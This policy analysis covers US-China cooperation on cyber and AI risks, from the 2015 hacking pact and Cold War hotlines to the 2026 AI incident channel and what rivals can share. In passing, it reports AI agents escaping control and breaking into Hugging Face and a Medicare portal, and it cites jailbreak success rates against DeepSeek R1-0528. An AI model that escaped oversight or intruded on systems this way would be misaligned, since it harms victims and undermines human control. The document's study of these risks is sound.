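In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye used its own records to check whether China had kept its promise. It identified 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. Networks in the United States were affected in 182 of the break-ins. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than 5 in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

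FireEye itself was more careful, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. It gave three other reasons for the decline. Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units and stopping officials from using state resources for private gain. Public reports, including one by FireEye in 2013, had exposed Chinese groups. The United States had also brought charges and threatened sanctions. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, adds that the hackers may have become better at hiding or chosen fewer targets, and that companies may have improved their defences. He also points out that a count of break-ins can't show whether China kept this particular promise, because that depends on whether stolen information went to Chinese companies.

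Roughly half of the decline in FireEye's figures came before July 2015 and half after it. The agreement therefore can't explain the whole decline, but it may still have contributed. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, when China had good reason to avoid embarrassment and sanctions. The figures for the last months may also be too low, since victims often take months to discover a break-in.

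Even in the quiet period, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software could help either an air force or a commercial manufacturer, so an outsider who sees the theft can't tell whether it broke the agreement.

The ministers' meetings began in December 2015. In 2017, under President Trump, a new dialogue replaced them, and both governments reaffirmed the promise. In December 2018, the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and firms that manage other companies' computers. It said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. In the Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, the deputy attorney general said the activity violated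 China's 2015 commitment. China denied the accusations, and no court has tried the two men.

If the charges are true, China broke its promise within about three years. Part of the hacking may have moved from the army to the security ministry, whose hackers were harder to catch. But this doesn't show that the agreement was worthless. A credible threat of sanctions coincided with a large fall in visible break-ins. By 2018 the United States was already imposing tariffs on China, partly over technology theft, so China may have had less left to lose by cheating.

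### A message to Moscow in 2016

In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three ways for their governments to communicate about cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had passed messages about missiles and arms control since the late 1980s, would also carry questions and warnings about cyberattacks around the clock. A direct telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

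These links were supposed to stop the United States and Russia from misreading an attack. If malicious traffic from Russian computers struck an American power company, Washington could ask whether the Russian government knew about it before deciding how to respond. The United States suspended a related working group after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the links stayed open.

The best-known use of these channels came during the 2016 American election campaign. Russian military hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic Party, and other attackers had probed state election systems. President Obama warned Putin in person in September. On 31 October, eight days before the vote, his administration sent another warning through the nuclear centres. It told Russia that the United States had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against election systems and would regard meddling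 as unacceptable interference. According to a later Washington Post account, Russia confirmed receipt the next day but did not reply until after the election, when it denied the accusation.

The channel carried an official message that Moscow could not mistake for a forgery, and the Americans knew it had arrived. But it couldn't make Russia tell the truth or undo the theft of the emails, which WikiLeaks was still publishing in the last days of the campaign. American officials saw no successful attack on vote counting, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether one was planned or whether the warning stopped it.

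A line of this kind is most useful when the receiving government does not know about the attack and would want to stop it. This could happen if an AI agent escaped from a company and broke into another country's systems, since the company's government might learn of the break-in from the victim. If the receiving government ordered the attack, the same message becomes an accusation, and the sender may not know which case it faces.

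### Vaccine from a country that was making the weapon

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught its more severe form. In 1958, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization's member states eradicate it worldwide. The Soviet Union had already eliminated the disease at home, but travellers could bring it back, as an artist returning to Moscow from India did in December 1959. Over the next two decades, the Soviet government donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

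The disease itself made this cooperation easier. Smallpox had no animal host, and most patients had a distinctive rash, so health workers could find an outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. A freeze-dried vaccine kept well in hot countries. The two superpowers could also count cases to see whether the campaign was working, without inspecting each other's laboratories.

Inspectors in those laboratories would have found that the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon throughout the campaign. The work continued after 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Ken Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 after serving as a deputy head of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. He later said that the military had stockpiled about 20 tonnes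 of the virus. Nobody has independently confirmed that amount, but other people who worked in the programme have also described its smallpox research. Zhdanov himself chaired a scientific council that guided the secret programme in the 1970s.

In 1971, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. The Soviet government hid the outbreak from the World Health Organization, even though it was supplying vaccine for the organisation's campaign to eradicate smallpox. Thirty years later, a retired Soviet general, Pyotr Burgasov, said that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused the outbreak. Some researchers think a natural infection is still possible.

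The eradication campaign succeeded anyway, because Soviet vaccine protected people whether or not the Soviet military was honest. But its success also made the virus more dangerous as a weapon for any state that had secretly kept it, because countries stopped vaccinating and each year more people grew up without immunity. Shared defences against AI attacks could have a similar weakness if countries came to depend on them and gave up their own, while one partner secretly kept a way around the shared ones.

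### With or without the main rivals

Governments have tried both including and excluding rivals in their response to cybercrime. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, and many of the gangs that use it work from Russia. In October 2021, the United States brought together about 30 countries in what became the Counter Ransomware Initiative. The initiative did not invite Russia or China, and has since grown to around 70 countries and international organisations.

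Members share information about attacks and the digital wallets that receive ransoms, and can ask one another for help. In 2023, dozens of them declared that their central governments should not pay ransoms. None of this is legally binding. Members can exchange details of an attack with less fear that the information will reach the attacker's protectors. But without Russia, the coalition can seize servers and money elsewhere but cannot arrest a hacker in Moscow.

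Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. The initiative can account for only part of this drop, because police in several countries had broken up two of the largest gangs' operations and more victims were refusing to pay.

The United States also tried to reach the criminals through Russia. In 2021, Presidents Biden and Putin set up expert talks on ransomware, and American officials passed on information about suspects. In January 2022, Russia's security service raided 14 alleged members of a gang called REvil and said that it had acted at American request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the talks ended. A Russian court later sent four of the men to prison, but the wider cooperation had lasted less than a year. The raids show that Russia could act against such gangs when it wanted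 to, which suggests that it had previously chosen not to.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is open to every state. Russia had promoted the idea, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted by only 79 to 60 to begin drafting it. Five years later, the Assembly adopted the text without a vote. Countries that join must outlaw acts such as hacking, keep a contact point available at all hours and help each other obtain electronic evidence. More than 60 states signed in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia and China but not the United States. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th state ratifies it.

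Human rights groups and technology companies object that the duty to share evidence is too broad. It covers any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no one attacked a computer, and some governments punish criticism that severely. They also worry that prosecutors could use the convention against researchers who look for security flaws. The convention's defenders reply that a state can refuse a request if it believes the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. This protects dissidents only if the state receiving the request refuses it.

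The same freedom to refuse cooperation limits what the convention can do about ransomware. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, and the convention allows this if the state submits the case to its own prosecutors. A government that protects a gang could open an investigation and let it drag on. The convention would be more useful against criminals whom neither government wants to protect, and these are also the most likely to count as a shared threat.

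### What cheating did to the cooperation

The four main cases differ in how clear the danger was, what a state risked by cheating, how easily the other side could detect the cheating, and how long the cooperation lasted.

| Case | Clarity of the threat | Cost of cheating to the cheater | Ease of detection | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K centre | High: a known fault and a known date | Low, but little to gain either | Low: the Pentagon couldn't tell whether Russian systems had failed | About two weeks of joint watches |
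| 2015 hacking agreement | Disputed: the United States saw China as the source | Sanctions and criminal charges | Low to moderate: slow, and the purpose of a theft was often unclear | About three years until formal American charges |
| 2013 cyber links | Low: incidents of uncertain origin | Almost none for a false denial | Low without good intelligence | Still working in 2016 |
| Smallpox eradication | High: visible cases and a measurable goal | Low while the weapon stayed secret | High for the disease, very low for the weapon | About two decades |

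A clear threat helped cooperation more than good relations did. The smallpox campaign continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the Y2K centre opened months after Russia had frozen military contacts with NATO. Smallpox caused a recognisable rash and the Y2K problem had a known date, but loss of control over AI has no such sign or date. A break-in by an AI agent looks much more like the incidents that the 2013 links handle, in which one government has evidence from its own networks and the other may deny everything.

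The ability to detect cheating mattered less than one might expect, because some cooperation is valuable even if a partner cheats. The Americans couldn't see inside Russia's warning system, but their own screens were just as useful to the Russian officers. They also couldn't see inside Soviet weapons laboratories, but the vaccine still worked. Repairs to widely used software would similarly help, even if the country that shared them kept other flaws secret for its own attacks.

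The 2015 agreement was valuable only if China stopped stealing, so every hidden theft made it worth less. A promise to contain dangerous AI models would have the same weakness.

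## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

Between 2023 and 2026, the United States and China endorsed a general declaration about AI risks, agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and said they would set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither has promised the other that it will contain dangerous AI models. American officials have also described understandings with China that appear in no published document. The officials may be right, but China could easily disown a promise that only the United States has announced.

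### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to keep talking and to support research, but the declaration did not oblige them to test models, report accidents or help one another. Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss AI directly.

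American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compares the two sides' separate accounts of the meeting. Both sides called the talks constructive, but the Americans had complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry.

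Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the failure on a mismatch between the delegations. The American delegation included technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Geopolitechs describes the delegations similarly but considers a calm meeting on such a sensitive subject a step forward. It adds that Beijing seemed to treat the AI talks, like earlier climate talks, partly as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States.

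At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment in nearly the same words, and it is still the most specific limit on AI that they have both put in writing. They gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment. The presidents did not define human control, so a leader with a few minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation might satisfy the wording. Neither country can check how the other's command system works.

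The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office, and the Trump administration at first showed little interest in holding one. In February 2025, China signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States refused to sign. According to Geopolitechs, the two governments' AI negotiations over the next year dealt mainly with chips and computing power.

### Beijing, May 2026

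Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the agreement by then, and the only American confirmation came from interviews.

Fox News asked Trump whether the United States and China might agree on guardrails. He said that they had talked about it and that "we want to have some guardrails", but that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite, and told CNBC about the planned protocol on best practices for keeping models from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement contained nothing so specific.

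Little happened in public over the next two months. On 24 July, after Trump said he and Xi would discuss AI again, a Chinese spokesman replied that Beijing was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in.

### One agreement in two texts

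The first session of the new dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. China's Ministry of Commerce said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade negotiations, would also lead the AI dialogue within the same consultation mechanism. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while his officials discussed them.

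Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on the last evening, and China published a list of eight outcomes the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the Chinese wording.

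| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for SI incidents | The two countries agree to establish one for AI incidents |
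| Name of the technology | The two sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no agreement on a name |

The two versions match almost phrase for phrase except for the name of the technology, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. This makes the promise to create a channel much firmer than anything from the May summit.

The United States and China have not clearly agreed on the name "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term, and that the White House presented its use as agreed. Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Foreign Ministry neither confirmed that Xi liked the term nor adopted it.

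The definition of "superintelligence" (SI) could matter in a binding agreement. Researchers reserve the term for systems that do not yet exist, whereas the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Under the researchers' definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The two governments probably mean the same thing for now, but a rule about when to send a warning would need the same definition in both languages.

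Each side also claimed more than the common text contains. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent's topics for future talks included the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, so he and Wang seem to agree about misuse. But the same article reports that Guo repeated China's call for a central UN role, which the American text does not mention.

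The fourth item on the Chinese list refers to an actual alliance, in which China and the United States fought side by side in the Second World War. The seventh item, on AI, does not promise that they will fight anything together. After the eight items, the two armed forces promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If AI agents attacked a military network, this military communication line might be more useful than the one for AI incidents.

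### The incident channel

Bessent seems to have been the channel's main backer. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on it in the talks just before the summit. In *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), the Hungarian news site Infostart reports that the two sides had already discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, and that Bessent had stressed the need for more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

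He explained its purpose on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American organisation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list this work on testing. It also reports that the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models.

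A hotline would be useful if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. In the article, which The Straits Times quotes in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he calls a hotline "a step in the right direction".

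Bessent's description fits this case only if the government already knows a model from its own country is to blame. If the victim in July had been a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington would have had nothing to report until OpenAI checked its records. Beijing would have needed to ask first, and neither government has said whether the channel is for questions as well as warnings.

Other basic terms are also missing:

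- **Threshold:** Neither government has defined a reportable incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked AFP whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.
- **Staff:** Neither has named the offices at each end. A finance ministry, a cyber agency and a military command would notice different incidents and have different powers to stop them.
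- **Reply:** Neither has said whether the recipient must acknowledge a warning, investigate it or act on it.

The published agreement of 2026 is one sentence long. Like the nuclear hotline agreement of 1963, it does not require warnings or replies, but the 1963 agreement also set out how the United States and the Soviet Union would run and equip their line.

There is no public evidence that the channel was operating by late November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes it more cautiously than the two governments did in September. It reports an agreement in principle "to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation were still unclear. The governments could have tested the channel without announcing it, but a secret channel would do little to reassure companies or other countries.

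The delay is not a bad sign in itself. Washington and Moscow took about ten weeks to put their hotline into service after signing the memorandum, and ten weeks from the end of Xi's visit is early December. However, Washington and Moscow had already settled the technical details when they signed.

The status of the November exchange was also unclear. The governments had not announced a separate date for it by 17 November, and by 24 November no session was publicly known to have happened apart from the leaders' meeting. The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they would have another chance to settle the details.

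### What did the two leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carries this account, calls these "safety risks", while Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, quotes Xinhua's "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so Xi could have meant accidents, attacks or both.

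The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Xi urged cooperation on AI in general, whereas Bessent described an agreement about weapons and war. The Chinese summary neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account.

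Even Bessent's description is ambiguous. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which could include a drone's choice of target. Later in the interview, he said only that no major military operation should begin without a human (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Under the narrower version, a commander could approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines. Both armed forces have reasons to prefer that version. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents.

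That day, the leaders also issued a written declaration with Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Since they could sign a nuclear declaration, the lack of a text on military AI suggests that their understanding on AI was looser or that they had not had time to negotiate the wording.

At a White House press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", though in September he had said he was reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He had told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but later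 spoke to Fox News of "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He was wrong about the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, which an American company's agents carried out. Bessent also heads the American side of the dialogue, so a Chinese official deciding whether to report an escaped agent might expect Washington to use the report as further proof that Chinese models are dangerous.

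### Why did the talks revive in 2026?

Many observers point to Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. The day before the presidents met in Beijing, Singer wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Bessent had warned that AI could be used against American banks on a large scale. In his CNBC interview that week, he went almost directly from discussing the "step function jump" in Mythos's abilities to discussing the coming talks with China.

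Singer also sees a change in China. By Singer's account, only the Americans had come to Geneva to discuss extreme risks. The Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

The United States and China may have had different reasons to be alarmed by Mythos. The US government saw it as a warning of what criminals and rivals might soon be able to do. China, whose state security minister later warned about Mythos, also saw it as an American company's tool. China might therefore have wanted talks because it feared the United States, rather than a danger that both countries face.

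In May, Bessent talked about best practices and keeping models from non-state actors. By September, the two sides wanted a way to report incidents. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents may explain this change, because governments had just seen what such an incident might look like. They cannot explain why the talks revived, since they became public after the May announcement.

American confidence is a second possible reason. Trump and Bessent stressed in May that China was well behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that Trump's belief in this lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. This helps explain why Trump allowed the talks, but not why he or Xi wanted them. A leader who expects to win might also see no need to negotiate. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage,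 according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he is right, confidence makes the United States willing to share warnings but not to slow down.

The clearest influence on the talks has been the wider thaw between the two countries. Trade negotiators run the AI dialogue, and China's list of outcomes in September also included $30 billion worth of reciprocal tariff reductions and two pandas for Atlanta. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's emphasis on stable relations in May as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, similarly argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in November that Beijing has to stop a "spiral" of export controls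 and sees Trump as its best chance of doing so.

The Geneva talks also came out of a summit that was meant to steady relations. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the governments discuss AI when they are trying to get along in general. But Xi called for coordination on AI even though Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Discussion of AI may have become somewhat less dependent on trade relations. Or a friendly sentence in a summary may have committed China to so little that there was no reason to leave it out.

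Trump's turn towards "joint guardrails" may also have had domestic causes. KJZZ connects it to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

The thaw probably best explains when the talks resumed and who leads them, while Mythos and the break-ins better explain what they are about. The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of timing and what officials chose to say in public. If the talks depend mainly on the thaw, they could end with the next trade dispute, but fear of AI accidents could sustain them, since it is likely to grow as models become more capable.

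### Closer to a hotline than to an alliance

Neither government has claimed to have an alliance against AI threats. No text or interview mentions a duty to help the other during an attack. Bessent's account of Shenzhen, if accurate, describes two countries restraining their own armed forces, which is closer to arms control than to an alliance.

The agreement on the channel goes beyond talk, because both governments published the same promise to create it. If the channel works, it will be a modest risk-reduction arrangement, since nothing published so far would require either side to use it. By late November, the two governments had not shown that they had built it. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. For the channel, that would mean at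 least named offices, a shared definition of an incident and regular test messages, such as those Washington and Moscow sent over their hotline every hour.

The AI dialogue's connection to trade could become a weakness. The two officials responsible for it also negotiate tariffs, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, they will be responsible for both discussing an escaped AI agent and retaliating against each other's exports. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, kept their annual reviews apart from politics.

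## What could rivals share to protect systems without arming each other?

The United States and China announced an incident channel in September 2026 but have still not agreed on what to share through it. Agreeing on this is the difficult part, because a warning about an escaped agent also reveals what the agent can do, and a fix for a software flaw reveals where the flaw is. What a rival could gain depends on exactly what the other side shares, so general arguments for or against "cooperation on AI safety" are little help in deciding what to share.

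### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four ways joint safety research can backfire. It can make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It can expose other secrets, for example when researchers need details of a power grid to judge whether AI could attack it. It can also let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides write.

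They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre. Protocols are written procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software tools, and evaluations test what models can do.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival's AI | Exposure of other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
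|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification methods are nearly as safe because they confirm claims instead of improving systems. For example, a method for checking how much computing power a company used to train a model does little to improve the company's next model. The two sides can also agree in advance on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

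Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may notice how its owner protects it, and a partner could build a backdoor into the verification tools to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find hidden weaknesses. Rivals have worked together on such methods before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to compare ways of checking a limit on tests.

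The ratings are the informed judgements of 22 people, who all worked at institutions in Europe or North America. A Chinese group might worry more about inspections. The paper also doesn't weigh the benefits of each area. Protocols are safe to share largely because they transfer so little, which also limits how much they can help. Verification could be worth more, since a promise to contain dangerous models loses its value if cheating is easy to hide. But the methods are immature, and formal proofs that software meets its specification do not yet work for language models.

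In January 2025, RAND advised favoring incident reporting and risk-management procedures over technical exchange. Following that advice would allow work on protocols but exclude most research on verification. Developers could use a shared test of a model's hacking ability to train that ability, and research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Even a purely protective technique could encourage China to put AI into weapons sooner, just as better brakes might encourage someone to drive faster.

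RAND argues that even if Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, a lead of a few months could matter. It also expects the United States to learn something from nontechnical exchange, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) favours an exchange of technical best practices, which RAND would avoid. The exchange would be modest, with no negotiated agreement, and would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The disagreement is partly about the word "technical", which covers both a rule for isolating a test environment and a method for getting the most dangerous answers out of a model. Asking what the recipient would learn and could do with it is more useful than asking whether the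 information is technical. By that measure, vocabulary is the least sensitive thing to share and live help during an attack is the most sensitive.

### Shared words, alerts and tests

Soon after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed that China and the United States develop a common vocabulary for AI risks. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. 최 reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, published by the Korean news site Newspim, that neither country would have to share core technology or model weights. They would agree on how much autonomy makes an AI system dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. Liu prefers responses that scale with the danger over fixed red lines, because he thinks the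 technology moves too fast for anyone to know where to draw them.

The United States and China would have some common ground to start from. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from both countries, in the original languages, and found areas of strong and moderate overlap. But similar documents can hide different priorities. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (Geopolitechs), whose writer has attended unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that Chinese participants used "AI safety" mainly for existing concerns, including chip restrictions and content rules.

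Translation is another problem. In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in a *zhineng baofa*. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) translates this as "intelligence explosion", which usually means AI rapidly improving itself, but notes that some Chinese readers understand a looser "intelligence burst". An agreement to warn each other about an intelligence explosion would not necessarily cover an intelligence burst.

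A shared vocabulary gives a rival almost nothing to attack with, although it reveals what the other side worries about. A rival is more likely to misuse the vocabulary by proposing a definition that burdens only one side. Liu, for instance, wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks because most of their best models are closed. The United States could respond with a definition of dangerous release that mainly covers Chinese open-weight models.

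**Incident alerts** are more sensitive because they reveal that a laboratory has lost control of an agent, roughly how capable the agent is, and that the laboratory's defences have a gap. The recipient could search for the same gap or try to capture a copy of the agent's tools. The sender could also issue a false alert, which might persuade a rival to disconnect an important network or show the sender how quickly the rival reacts.

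The safest way to share **testing methods** is to explain how to run a test without revealing its results. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a copy of a Foreign Affairs essay, applies this to biology. One kind of test puts people with different levels of expertise in a secure laboratory and measures whether AI helps them make a substance faster than published papers alone would. Governments could compare laboratory safety rules and choose harmless substitutes for dangerous substances. They would withhold the prompts that draw the most help from a model and the biological knowledge that would make its answers dangerous.

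Safeguards can be divided in a similar way. Engineers can discuss filters that check a model's answers from outside without explaining how they built the model, but methods that need access to its inner workings would stay off limits. According to the essay, better Chinese safeguards would serve American interests. In American government research, standard techniques for getting round safeguards worked 94 per cent of the time on R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 8 per cent of the time on comparable American models. R1-0528 dates from 2025 and a rival government tested it, but anyone could download it, including a criminal in the United States.

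But a test shared without its most effective prompts may miss the danger. If American testers find that a model helps with a pathogen only after a certain trick, Chinese testers who don't know the trick may pass a similar model as safe. Sharing the trick would fix that but would also show them how to get the same help themselves.

### Software flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that a program's maker doesn't yet know about, so named because the maker has had no days to repair it. Someone who receives a warning about one learns which product is weak and often how to trigger the flaw, which may be enough to break into hospitals that haven't yet installed a repair.

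Even a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers compare the new version of a program with the old one. In early 2017, Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used for spying for years. A month later, unknown hackers published the agency's stolen tool for exploiting it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware, which Washington blamed on North Korea, used the flaw to spread to about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England, and also struck Russia's interior ministry and Chinese universities. The repair had been available for two months, but many organisations had not installed it.

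#### How the two governments handle flaws

The United States decides whether to disclose newly discovered flaws through the **Vulnerabilities Equities Process**, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. Officials from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the CIA, then weigh how many people the flaw endangers against its value for spying, police work or military operations. They vote if they can't agree. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the product's maker within seven working days. If they keep it secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

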